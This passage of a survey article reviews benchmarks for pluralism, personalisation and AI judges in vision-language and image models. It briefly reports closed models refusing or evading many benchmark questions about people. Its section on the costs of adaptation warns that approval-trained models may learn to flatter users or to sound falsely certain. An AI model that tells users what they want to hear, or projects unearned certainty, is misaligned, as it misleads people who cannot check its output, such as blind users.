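However, the distance between two human samples is not a strict limit. In the wedding example, the perfect model's distance is 0.12, while two samples of ten people would be about 0.17 apart on average because both contain chance error. The samples also have to be the same size, since small samples inflate Wasserstein distance. When *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reduced its models' data to the size of its human groups' data, the average distance between two models rose from 2.38 to 2.77.

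### Counting the viewpoints an answer covers

Distance measures suit models that give short answers many times. If a model gives everyone the same long answer, benchmark designers can instead check how many people find their own view in it.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, did this for eight text models and 60 questions. Fifteen questions were about US politics, and 45 came from PRISM and covered subjects such as work, religion and family. The 1,208 participants matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each answered three questions, so every question had about 60 people. For each question, a participant:

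1. wrote a short answer;
2. rated how far each model's answer represented their own perspective, from 1 to 5;
3. voted on at least ten answers by other participants.

A clustering program grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give the model's answer an average rating of at least 4. The model's coverage is the share of viewpoints it covers. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to how many people hold it.

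On gun control, for example, the program found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, which 61% and 5% of participants held, so its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage was 0.66. The other seven models covered none.

Adjusted for question difficulty, average coverage across eight models ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. The other six were GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. An answer that satisfied only one group per question would score 0.17. Together, the eight models' answers covered 0.69 of the viewpoints. On the weighted version of the measure, only DeepSeek V3 (0.53) scored higher than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question (0.52).

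The models' ranking depended on the subject. o4-mini came first on the political questions and seventh on the others, while DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others. Models with higher coverage also tended to look more politically slanted in an earlier study (a correlation of −0.41). With only seven models this could be chance, but a plausible explanation is that a bland middle position can seem neutral without representing anybody's views.

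#### Weak points in the score

The clusters reflect real disagreement. Participants approved of 85% of the statements they saw from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. But some groups are tiny. On gay conversion therapy, the program found 13 viewpoints, and the published scores imply that 11 of them belonged to one person each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered the views of 82% of participants on that question, yet its unweighted coverage was 0.15, because that score can count one person with an unusual view as much as dozens of people who agree with one another.

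Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions, and they report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. But each of these tests used Gemini's predictions for only one model and kept the human scores for the other seven. Comparing all eight predicted scores directly with the eight human ones gives a rank correlation of about 0.26, partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first in Gemini's predictions but seventh in people's ratings. The automated scores for three newer models (0.35 for Grok-4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro) are therefore much less certain than the human ones.

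Coverage can also change with the information a model has about the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits people's free-form comments into separate claims and checks how many appear in a model's answer. Models covered fewer of these claims when the user had revealed a belief.

### Coverage without a list of viewpoints

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) counts how many individual human answers a model covers, because stories, like pictures, don't divide neatly into viewpoints. A program converts each text into a position in a mathematical space where similar texts are close together. A human answer is covered if at least one model answer lies within a fixed radius of it. The radius is the median distance from a human answer to its 15th-nearest neighbour. A second score, the in-boundary rate, is the share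 of model answers within this radius of at least one human answer.

In one example, four people suggest uses for a rope: "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model suggests lassoing cattle, creating a swing and using the rope as a lash. The model covers three of the four human answers, and two of its three answers fall within the range of human answers.

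To estimate a noise ceiling, Yang and colleagues split the human answers into two equal samples and measured how much of one sample the other covered. They then tested samples of the same size from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Ministral-8B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is.

| Task | Coverage by other people | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 |
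|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The models fell furthest behind people on unusual answers. Each model added to a combination helped less than the one before, and the combined answers still covered less of the range of human answers than a single human sample did.

Raising the temperature widened coverage but lowered the in-boundary rate for rope uses from 0.97 to 0.92. Yang and colleagues suggest that answers outside the boundary may be less useful. But the second human sample had a rate of 0.90, so people's answers fell outside the boundary slightly more often than the models' answers did, even at the higher temperature.

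These are small, older models, and the fan-fiction test is not an exact comparison because the human texts were excerpts from a fan site, while the models wrote complete stories in response to a prompt. Yang and colleagues present their framework as a test of distributional pluralism, but coverage doesn't measure how often each answer occurs. A model could give a common answer and a rare one equally often and still get a full score. Wu and Bodhwani classify the study under Overton pluralism for this reason.

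### Scoring by user profile

A benchmark can avoid the question of proportions by telling the model who is asking. *DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with 23,763 text items built from the profiles of PRISM's users, who were born in 74 countries or regions. GPT-4o turned each user's stated preferences, such as a high rating for creativity or a low one for safety, into questions, each with one answer that fits the profile and one that doesn't. The model under test is given the profile and writes its own answer, which three AI judges compare with the other two.

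Claude Sonnet 4.5 fitted the profile in 79.3% of cases, followed by GPT-4o (71.3%), Mistral Medium 3 (67.5%), Doubao-1.5-Pro (64.9%) and DeepSeek-V3 (62.6%). GPT-4o, Doubao and DeepSeek were also the judges. A person reviewed 200 of the verdicts and agreed with 86.5% of them.

A high score shows that a model can follow a description of a person, but it doesn't show how often the model would serve that person well without the description. The original users also didn't judge the answers, and in PRISM, users' stated preferences only weakly matched the reasons they later gave for their choices.

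The five models scored between 5.6% and 27.8% for Brazil, and between 82.9% and 94.9% for Portugal. Brazil's scores may describe a single person, because the lowest and highest match 1/18 and 5/18, and one user with six conversations and three questions about each would produce 18 items. Liang and colleagues warn that their results don't represent national populations.

### Should a model copy a population's proportions?

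A model shouldn't reproduce the full range of human answers to questions of fact. If 15% of people think that a poisonous mushroom in a photograph is edible, a vision-language model that copied their proportions would give dangerous advice to 15 users in every 100. Harmful preferences are harder to handle, because no answer key separates them from merely unpopular ones. Designers can leave some views out of the answers a model is meant to match, but they then decide whose preferences count, and people with minority views have reason to worry about that.

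Wu and Bodhwani separate describing opinion from deciding how to act on it. A model that estimates survey results should reproduce the population's proportions. A tool for public debate might deliberately overrepresent neglected arguments, and another system might prioritize the worst-served group. On this view, the distance between the distributions of model and human answers is a useful description of any model, but it measures quality only if the model is meant to reproduce the human distribution.

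Overton pluralism doesn't require a model to reproduce the proportion of people who hold each view, but it still requires a decision about which views to include. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of what counts as "reasonable", and for whom. Poole-Dayan and colleagues in effect accept every group that their clustering program finds, so a model loses points for leaving out a group's view even if that view is harmful or mistaken.

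For images, the dispute is partly about which prompts call for variety. After Google's Gemini drew America's Founding Fathers as people of colour, some critics said it had failed to recognise when it clearly shouldn't show a range of people. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) replies that there may be no clear line, since audiences praised the musical *Hamilton* for similar casting. Designers who give a benchmark one target for each prompt decide such disputes in advance, so they should at least publish the target.

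### Randomness and representation

Random answers can match a population's proportions without representing the people in it. In the first table, the judge that picked ratings at random had the smallest distances, although its ratings didn't depend on the picture. On a picture that everyone rates 5, it would have a total variation of 0.8 and a Wasserstein distance of 2.0, which are poor scores. A benchmark therefore needs both items on which people agree and items on which they disagree.

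A model that matches the proportions of human answers can also satisfy fewer people than one that always gives the majority answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer picture A, 40% prefer picture B, and a model returns one picture at random in those proportions. Users get the picture they prefer 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Always returning A would satisfy 60% of users, and returning both pictures would satisfy everyone. Random variation does ensure that people still see pictures like B, which may matter to a culture as a whole, but it doesn't direct those pictures to the people who want them.

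The result also depends on how researchers obtain the model's proportions. They can sample many answers, use the probability the model assigns to each option, or ask the model to state percentages. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), language models came much closer to human shares when they stated a distribution (distances of 0.011 to 0.023) than when they gave single answers (0.056 to 0.090). A model can therefore describe how people disagree even when its own answers don't reflect that disagreement. *The One-Word Census* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions can't answer at random even on request.

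### Applying these scores to generated images

To compare a model's pictures with people's preferences, benchmark designers would have to generate many pictures from one prompt and label what each shows. They would also need to know what share of a specific population wants each kind of picture, and how much that share varies between samples of people.

Researchers have combined some of these steps. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) generates a set of pictures, has an AI model label their attributes, and rewrites the prompts until the share of pictures with each attribute matches a target. The user sets that target, so it doesn't describe a population. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) compares the people in generated pictures with a reference population and identifies the choice of reference as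 a main challenge. Like VisionValueBench, both measure what pictures show, not how many people want each kind.

A small set of pictures can differ substantially from the target distribution by chance, even if the model matches that distribution. In an example from *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), FLUX.1-dev generated 16 bookkeepers, and a classifier labelled 12 as White and four as Latino. After training for variety, the model generated seven White, two Black, three Asian, one Indian and three Latino bookkeepers. If the target were equal shares of the five groups, total variation would fall from 0.60 to 0.24. A model that chose among the groups with equal probability would still average 0.20 across sets of 16 pictures, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

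Labelling errors, like those in VisionValueBench's automatic labels, can distort the shares much more. If a labeller mistook half of the pictures like B for pictures like A, a model with a perfect 60 to 40 split would appear to have an 80 to 20 split.

A large human sample can reveal differences between models and people that accuracy alone does not show. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) collected predictions from about 100 people per video clip about whether objects would touch. The model V-JEPA2 was right 73.2% of the time, and people were right 74.2% of the time. But agreement between models, corrected for chance, was 0.31 higher than agreement between models and people, so their patterns of answers differed despite similar accuracy. The same comparison would work for preferences if 100 people judged each picture.

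Coverage may be easier to apply to images, because Yang and colleagues' method is closely related to measures researchers already use to compare generated images with real ones. A preference benchmark would need a human sample of pictures that people made or chose, since ordinary wedding photographs show what weddings look like but not which pictures people want.

Designers could also adapt the method of Poole-Dayan and colleagues. They would show each rater a set of pictures from one model and ask whether at least one shows the kind of wedding dinner the rater had in mind. They would group the raters by their votes on a separate, varied collection of pictures, and a model would cover a group if most of its members said yes to the model's set. Designers could set a minimum group size before collecting votes, to avoid counting one person's taste as a viewpoint.

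## Testing whether a model adapts to one person's preferences and needs

A model can match the spread of answers in a population and still give the wrong one to the person asking. Benchmarks test for fit with one person in three ways, depending on where the information about that person comes from. A guest who likes picture B may state the preference in the prompt, for example by writing "everyone sits on the floor". If the guest doesn't state it, the model has to infer it from pictures the guest chose before. Or the person's situation may determine what they need, as with the blind guest who needs to know what a photograph shows.

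### Preferences stated in the prompt

In *A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models*, Gao, Hadfield-Menell and Ma (2026) test models on preferences that differ between people, such as whether to sort the books on a shelf by colour or alphabetically. They call these preferences dynamic because the model learns of them only when the user states them. Each test item has a photograph, a stated preference, a question and four possible actions.

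GPT-5 mini wrote the items in several roles. As generator, it drafted the preference, question and answers from a photograph. As reviewer, it checked the draft against a list of faults, such as a wrong description of the scene or more than one correct answer. As revisor, it fixed the fault the reviewer had picked. Once the reviewer found no faults, GPT-5 mini answered the item itself.

Half the items state a typical preference and half an atypical one. In a second version of the test, lettered boxes mark objects in the photograph and the answers mention objects only by letter, which forces a model to look at the picture. Five people on Prolific answered each item, and the team kept the items on which a majority chose the same answer. These were 76 of the 84 items that had no boxes and 36 of the 44 that did.

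| Model | No boxes, typical | No boxes, atypical | Boxes, typical | Boxes, atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 91.9% | 97.4% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 92.3% | 68.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 91.9% | 89.7% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.5% | 92.3% | 68.8% | 80.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.7% | 84.6% | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 40.5% | 46.2% | 56.3% | 40.0% |

Models scored higher on the atypical items in nine of the 12 comparisons, although unusual preferences ought to be harder because models see them less often in training. Gao and colleagues suggest that the atypical preferences and answers were more contrived and detailed, so a model could match one to the other without much reasoning or a close look at the picture. The human participants also found these items slightly easier.

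A test this small can distinguish GPT-4.1 from InstructBLIP-7B, but it can't rank the best models. GPT-5 mini leads GPT-4.1 by two items in one version and one in the other, and GPT-5 mini generated the items. The test also provides little evidence about satisfaction, because the participants judged which action would suit somebody else's preference. A stricter version would keep the picture and the four answers the same, change only the preference, and give credit only if the model's answer changed to match.

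Real users may also mention a preference long before it matters. *MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 vision-language models by telling them what a person likes and dislikes, then asking questions such as which activity in a picture that person would enjoy most. Open models averaged 52.8% on the preference questions, and 46.0% when ten turns of unrelated chat came before the question. Closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged only 37.0% without the chat and 34.7% with it. Refusals partly explain the closed models' lower scores. One model gave evasive answers to 2,237 of the benchmark's 7,501 questions about people.

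An assistant with a stored profile has to decide which parts of it matter. *A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Multimodal Personalized Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Lhim and Park, 2026) tests this by giving models reference photographs and a written profile, much of it irrelevant to the question. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 83.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-5 scored 98.3% when predicting something from written habits or preferences alone, but 64.0% when it had to recognise things in a scene and then count or add up facts about them. These models seem to apply a preference easily once they have found the right one.

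### Preferences inferred from past choices

For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 pictures made by Flux 2 and Nano Banana. Each picture received ratings from 15 people, who used a slider from "bad" to "excellent". Each person rated 365 pictures on average.

The reward model, PAMELA, takes in the picture, its prompt, labels for its content and style, and details about the rater, such as age and gender. It also learns a numerical code for each person from their ratings. A new person has no code, so PAMELA uses 15 pictures the person has rated to find the five most similar people in its training data, then blends those five people's codes.

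The PAMELA evaluation checks whether the model ranks two pictures in the same order as a person who rated both. It averages accuracy across 27 new people, giving each person equal weight regardless of how many pictures they rated. PAMELA's accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which gives a picture the same score for every viewer.

Those two points may not come from personalisation, because PAMELA had trained on ratings of the same kind of pictures, made with the same slider, and HPSv3 had not. In a separate test averaged over three datasets, Maerten and colleagues removed the personal code. Accuracy for new people, whose codes had been borrowed from similar people, rose from 70.6% to 71.9%. For people in the training data, whose codes had been learned from hundreds of their own ratings, it fell from 73.1% to 71.2%.

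Pairs on which two people disagree test personalization more cleanly, because a model that gives each item the same score for everyone will match exactly half of their choices. On such pairs, PAMELA was right 61.4% of the time for people it had seen before and 55.2% for new people.

The team also used PAMELA to rewrite prompts for six people from the training data, who then voted on the resulting pictures. Pictures tuned for the viewer scored 1,065 on a Bradley–Terry scale, pictures tuned for one of the other five scored 1,038, and pictures from the original prompts scored 1,016. These scores imply that viewers would choose a picture tuned for them over the original 57% of the time, but over one tuned for somebody else only 54% of the time. About half of the improvement therefore came from changes that everyone liked.

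#### Working from reasons

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) describes PIGReward, a system that uses written reasons instead of a numerical code. It consists of two tuned copies of the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B. For each of a person's past choices, the first copy generates reasons why they may have preferred the winner. The second uses these reasons to generate criteria for that person, who doesn't have to write any. It then scores two new pictures on each criterion and adds up the scores.

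To build PIGBench, the PIGReward team had people rank four pictures for each of 5 to 15 loosely worded prompts, which gave 75 records. PIGReward correctly predicted 84.9% of choices, compared with 67.9% for UnifiedReward, the best general model. That gap probably overstates what personalisation would add in everyday use, because the team had removed sets of pictures that were unlikely to divide people. The published scores are also consistent with a test of only 53 or 106 comparisons, which would give the 84.9% a margin of error of seven to ten points. On Pick-a-Pic, PIGReward led the best general model by about four points.

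Simply giving GPT-4o the same history of a person's choices didn't work as well. It scored 64.2% on PIGBench and 46.9% on Pick-a-Pic.

#### One set of weights per person

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, measure the gain more directly, by comparing a personalised model with a version of itself that treats everyone alike. The model, PAT, scores each picture on 50 visual dimensions, which the team condensed from about 500 attributes such as art style and colour palette. It then adds these scores up with weights for the person:

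r = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λ₅₀s₅₀

Here *s* is the picture's score on a dimension and λ is how much the person cares about that dimension. The difference between two pictures' totals replaces the difference between two models' strengths in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose there were only two dimensions, formality and warm light. Picture A scores 2 and 1, and picture B scores 0 and 2. For a guest with weights 0.5 and 0.2, A totals 1.2 and B totals 0.4, so the guest should choose A 69% of the time. For a guest who dislikes formality as much as the first one likes it, with weights −0.5 and 0.2, A totals −0.8 and B still totals 0.4, so this guest should choose A only 23% of the time.

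Much as HUMAINE's formula does for groups, PAT starts everyone from weights that fit the whole population and penalises departures from them.

The team tested PAT on 631 Pick-a-Pic users, with 50 choices from each set aside.

| Test | Personalised | General | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAMELA, new users | 66.3% | 64.3% | HPSv3 |
| PIGReward, PIGBench | 84.9% | 67.9% | UnifiedReward |
| PIGReward, Pick-a-Pic | 63.8% | 59.9% | UnifiedReward-Think |
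| PAT, Pick-a-Pic | 77.1% | 69.5% | PAT with the same weights for everyone |

Personal weights added 5.5 to 7.9 points, depending on how many past choices a user had. This is better evidence than PAMELA's two points, but these users wrote their own prompts, so the weights may partly reflect what each user liked to ask for.

#### What limits the gain

Some of the remaining errors come from noise in the ratings. When Maerten and colleagues ignored pairs that a person had rated similarly, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80%. People are also inconsistent. In *Predicting A Creator's Preferences In, and From, Interactive Generative Art* (2020), participants faced the same design choices for three random variations of an artwork, and their first two answers predicted the third 81% of the time. If Pick-a-Pic's users are about that consistent, PAT's 77% leaves little room for improvement, but choosing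 settings for an artwork is a different task from choosing between two finished pictures.

Bai and colleagues also tested the method on simulated users who never contradict themselves, and it predicted about 90% of their choices. This doesn't prove that inconsistency explains the lower accuracy for real people, because the simulated users judged pictures by exactly the five measures the model was given. A real person may care about something that none of PAT's 50 dimensions captures.

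More examples of a person's preferences help at first. PIGReward improved steadily as the number of past choices rose from one to eight. With five rated pictures per new user, PAMELA did slightly worse than HPSv3. It did best with 15 and less well with 20 or 25. The PAMELA team compared these settings on the test users, so the peak at 15 may be partly luck.

Collecting more choices from each person is unlikely to fix the remaining errors on its own. PAMELA was trained on about 320 ratings per person, yet it got only 61.4% of the disputed pairs right for people in its training data. Better models should help, since PAT gained about 2.5 points when its picture scorer was trained together with the personal weights.

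A benchmark could separate these causes by showing each person some pairs twice, to estimate the highest accuracy a model could be expected to reach for that person, and by reporting results separately for pairs on which people disagree. It should also report how many people the personalised model serves worse than the general one, since an average can hide them.

### Needs set by the situation

Sighted and blind people want different things from a description, partly because sighted people can already see the picture. *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (2021) measured this for charts by having 30 blind and 90 sighted readers rank four human-written descriptions by usefulness. One explained how the chart was built, one gave statistics such as the highest value, one described the overall trend, and one added outside context, such as that the 2008 financial crisis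 caused a fall in share prices.

Blind and sighted readers both valued the trend. Sighted readers also ranked context highly, while blind readers ranked it among the least useful and preferred the statistics. In their comments, 63% of the blind readers objected to an author's interpretations, and 41% of the sighted readers said the best descriptions told a story or offered deeper insight. A benchmark with only sighted raters would therefore reward commentary that most of these blind readers didn't want.

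The blind readers differed from the sighted readers in more than sight. They had more formal education and were recruited through personal contacts and Twitter. The blind readers also disagreed with each other. Most ranked the description of how the chart was built last, but it came first in 101 of their 450 rankings.

A person's needs also change with the setting. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) cites research in which visually impaired people wanted to know someone's hair colour on a dating site, a detail specific to that kind of site.

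Finding enough blind raters is difficult. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022) recruited 16 blind and low-vision people through email lists and notes that the crowd-work platforms researchers use for large samples are inaccessible to blind workers. A benchmark whose raters all come from such a platform may unintentionally exclude blind people.

#### Walking down a street

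Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, asked six blind or low-vision people to judge model descriptions of street scenes. The participants wanted a short overview followed by details, with directions and with distances in metres or steps. They found generic warnings to watch out for cars, which GPT-4o mini often added, less useful. They disagreed about how much detail to include, so preferences differed even among people with a similar need.

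The team then hired 25 sighted people to rate descriptions on a larger scale. Sighted raters can't judge how afraid a blind walker would feel, or how able to act, so the team replaced those questions with ones that anyone looking at the photograph can answer, such as whether the directions and distances are right. This is a sensible way to check facts, but the scores don't measure whether a blind person would trust the description enough to set off down the street.

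#### Listening to a video

An audio description of a video has to fit into the pauses in the video's soundtrack. Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)*, measured how long models' descriptions overlapped with speech in 101 YouTube videos of about five minutes each. The overlap averaged 0.26 seconds per video for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 8.9 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and between 30 and 52 seconds for the Qwen models.

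Seven blind or low-vision people then compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's descriptions with professional ones, on four videos each. They preferred the professional version in 15 of 28 cases (53.6%). Several wanted the model's denser detail for action or travel videos but the professionals' shorter descriptions for vlogs full of talk.

The video player cut off each description as soon as someone spoke, so the listeners never heard a description overlap with speech. Their votes can't show how much such overlaps would have bothered them. A benchmark would need to measure overlaps separately.

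### What adaptation can cost

A model needs information about a person to adapt to them. Bai and colleagues warn that both a person's history of choices and the weights learned from it may reveal sensitive information. *Life-Bench* (2026) tests what models can infer from years of someone's photographs. It uses invented accounts because publishing real ones would raise privacy and legal problems. This protects people, but it also means that the accounts have no real owners who can judge whether an answer suits them.

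Privacy also affects how to score refusals. MMPB counts a model's refusal to identify someone in a photograph as a wrong answer. Benchmark designers could report such refusals separately from mistakes.

A model may also guess a person's demographics and infer their taste from them. Kim, Lhim and Park built their profiles by having Gemini 2.5 Pro infer people's age and gender from photographs. This does little harm in a fictional profile, but a product that did the same would treat looks as evidence of preferences. When Maerten and colleagues steered pictures towards the average taste of different age groups, the younger groups got more saturated colours. This approach would poorly serve an older person who loves bright colours, and it would bring very little benefit. When the team removed demographic details from PAMELA, its accuracy for new people fell by only 0.3 points. DIVE's AI raters,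 prompted with demographic labels, were poor predictors too. To test for stereotyping, designers could give a model the same past choices with a different age or gender attached and measure how much its pictures change.

Finally, a model that learns what someone likes may learn to tell them what they want to hear. A picture of a wedding dinner only has to please the user, but a description of a photograph also has to be accurate, especially if the user can't check it. *CANVAS* (2026) cites evidence that blind people put too much trust in captions that sound certain, so a model trained on their approval might learn to sound certain whether or not it is right. Venugopalan and colleagues likewise warn that listeners can't easily spot an invented detail.

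Designers can test whether a model adapts to a user by changing only what the user believes. Suppose two blind guests send the model the same photograph of a wedding cake with walnuts on top. One says she thinks it is plain sponge, and the other says he thinks it has nuts. The model's two descriptions may differ in length, but both have to mention the walnuts.

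## Using AI models as judges

Most of the tests described so far need people to look at every new model's outputs, which is slow and expensive. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) paid professional annotators $85 an hour for *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) used 289 hours of annotators' time to make *Multi-Crit*, a benchmark with 425 pairs of answers. Benchmark designers therefore often replace raters with an automated judge, which can score a picture in under a second.

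### Reward models and prompted judges

A reward model gives each output a number. Developers train it on pairs that people have compared, using the Bradley–Terry formula with outputs in place of models. For each pair, training reduces the loss

L = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−(r_w − r_l)))]

where r_w is the score of the preferred output and r_l the score of the other. The loss shrinks as the preferred output's lead grows.

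Only the differences between a judge's scores matter, as on a leaderboard. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that the zero point can also shift from one prompt to the next. A picture that scores 0.8 for "a wedding dinner" may be worse than one that scores 0.3 for "a harbour at dawn". A benchmark should therefore count how often a model's picture outscores a rival's on the same prompt, rather than average the raw scores.

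A prompted judge is a general model, such as GPT-4o, that receives two outputs with written instructions, explains how they compare and picks the better one. Designers can change its instructions without retraining it, and people can read its reasons. But *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such judges are slow, give varying answers and can change their choice depending on which output comes first. Reward models are faster, but they give only a score, without an explanation.

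Chen and colleagues built a compromise called VL-MDR. For each question about an image, it picks the three most relevant of 21 qualities, scores the answer on each, and combines the scores using weights that depend on the question and the image. Unlike PAT's personal weights, these don't depend on who is asking, so two people with opposite tastes would get the same verdict.

### One correct answer per pair

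Researchers usually test a judge on pairs of outputs, each with one "correct" preference, and report how often the judge picks it. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 such pairs of answers from vision-language models, covering correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and questions about images. The best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right 72% of the time.

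VL-RewardBench, another common test, covers general questions, hallucination and reasoning. *BaseReward* (2025) explains the benchmark's two scores. Overall accuracy is the share of verdicts that match human preferences, and macro accuracy is the average of the category accuracies, so a large category can't dominate the result. GPT-4o's macro accuracy was 62.4% and VL-MDR's was 71.8%. A reward model from *Omni-Reward* reached 78.7%, helped by its 94.2% on hallucination. The model's training data included 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset designed to reduce hallucination.

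Li and colleagues show that a judge can do well on a preference benchmark mainly by spotting mistakes rather than by judging taste. They trained a judge to score a real caption above a copy with one fact changed, such as a red fence turned blue. They used human preference labels only to choose which layer of the underlying model, Qwen3-VL-32B, the judge should read. The judge beat GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench, with 72.4% overall accuracy against 65.8%. It was right on 81.0% of the hallucination pairs but only 47.5% of the general ones, slightly worse than guessing.

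#### How disagreement drops out

The newer Multimodal RewardBench 2 adds image generation, image editing and answers that mix text and images, alongside reasoning about images. Each of the four tasks has 1,000 pairs. For the three generation tasks, nine AI judges first compared each pair in both orders, and the team discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. The team dropped pairs if the ratings were more than four points apart, if their average was near the middle, or if the vote was tied. About half the pairs remained, and annotators agreed on 95.6% of those.

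Gemini 3 Pro scored between 74% and 80% depending on the task. GPT-5 averaged 72.2%, Qwen3-VL-32B 64.6% and GPT-4o 59.7%. GPT-4o is the judge in MM-AlignBench and WildVision-Bench, but Hu and colleagues consider it no longer suitable for evaluating the strongest models. The pairs in Hu and colleagues' test are harder than average because the team removed the easy ones. People scored above 90%, partly because the team also removed the pairs on which people disagreed.

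If the wedding dinner stayed in such a benchmark with the label "A", a judge that always chose A would score 100% on it while disagreeing with 40% of people. A judge that reproduced the split by choosing A six times in ten would average 60%, and one that perfectly predicted the minority's choice would score zero. The label would also be unreliable, because three raters drawn at random from a population split 60 to 40 would favor B by majority about 35% of the time.

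The same filtering can affect a judge's training. Chen and colleagues started with 414,200 preference pairs, some of which were votes from VisionArena and WildVision. They kept a pair only if all three AI judges agreed with the original label, which left 321,300. This removes careless votes, along with considered choices that the AI judges didn't share.

#### What the score predicts

Two judges with similar scores may prefer different things. Li and colleagues trained two small judges on different sets of altered captions. The judges scored about the same on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench (59.7% and 60.3%). But on VL-RewardBench, the first was better at reasoning (63.4% to 56.8%) and the second was better at catching hallucinations (78.4% to 72.0%).

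Researchers disagree about whether judges with higher benchmark scores are more useful. Hu and colleagues found that judges that scored higher on their benchmark were also better at picking the best of several outputs on four other tests. Li and colleagues found no such link. They retrained a judge on a captioning model's own successes and mistakes, and its accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell to 61.5%, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of two earlier judges. Yet the share of captions that mentioned absent objects was 5.1 percentage points lower among those the judge picked than among the model's ordinary captions.

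Both results may be true, because a benchmark can separate strong judges from weak ones without showing which of two similar judges suits a particular job. Designers still need to test a judge on outputs from the models they plan to compare.

### Several criteria for one pair

Multi-Crit replaces the single label with a separate label for each criterion. For open-ended questions about images, the criteria are completeness, use of visible detail, freedom from invented content, expressiveness and clarity. For reasoning problems, they are use of visible detail, logic, freedom from invented content, exploration of alternatives and efficiency. The judge sees one criterion at a time and has to ignore the others.

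Suppose two vision-language models describe a photograph of a wedding dinner. Answer A is short, clear and accurate. Answer B covers more of the scene but invents a violinist. Raters prefer B for completeness, but A for clarity and for not inventing content. Completeness therefore conflicts with both of the other criteria.

Suppose two AI judges compare responses A and B on three criteria. The first picks B, A and B, in that order, and the second picks A every time. Both get two of the three labels right, but Xiong and colleagues' three metrics distinguish between the two judges.

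| Metric | What it measures | Judge picking B, A, B | Judge picking A, A, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic accuracy | Share of items with every label right | 0 | 0 |
| Trade-off sensitivity | Share of items with a conflict where the judge names different winners for at least one conflicting pair of criteria | 1 | 0 |
| Conflict matching rate | Share of conflicts where the judge gets both labels right | 1/2 | 0 |

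A judge that always picks A may just be rating A better overall. Trade-off sensitivity detects this, but it gives credit for changing the verdict even if both verdicts are wrong. The conflict matching rate gives credit only if the verdicts on both sides of the conflict are right.

#### Results

Xiong and colleagues tested 25 models: seven proprietary ones, 14 open-weight ones and four that developers had fine-tuned as judges. The table shows percentage scores for five of them, all since superseded.

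| Judge | Open-ended: all labels right | Open-ended: conflicts matched | Open-ended: trade-offs noticed | Reasoning: all labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 32.78 | 43.11 | 64.56 | 53.17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.77 | 42.32 | 64.08 | 36.51 |
| GPT-5 | 29.77 | 38.52 | 62.62 | 45.24 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.43 | 33.73 | 64.08 | 37.30 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 18.06 | 8.38 | 16.50 | 11.90 |

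The best open-ended result, o4-mini's 32.78%, is low mostly because the metric requires a judge to get every label on an item right. Items have a little over three labels on average, and a judge that is right 70% of the time on each of three would get all three right only 34% of the time. o4-mini's average accuracy per criterion was 69.67%. The conflict matching rate is more worrying for anyone who wants a judge to follow instructions. o4-mini matched 43% of conflicts, while coin flips would match 25%.

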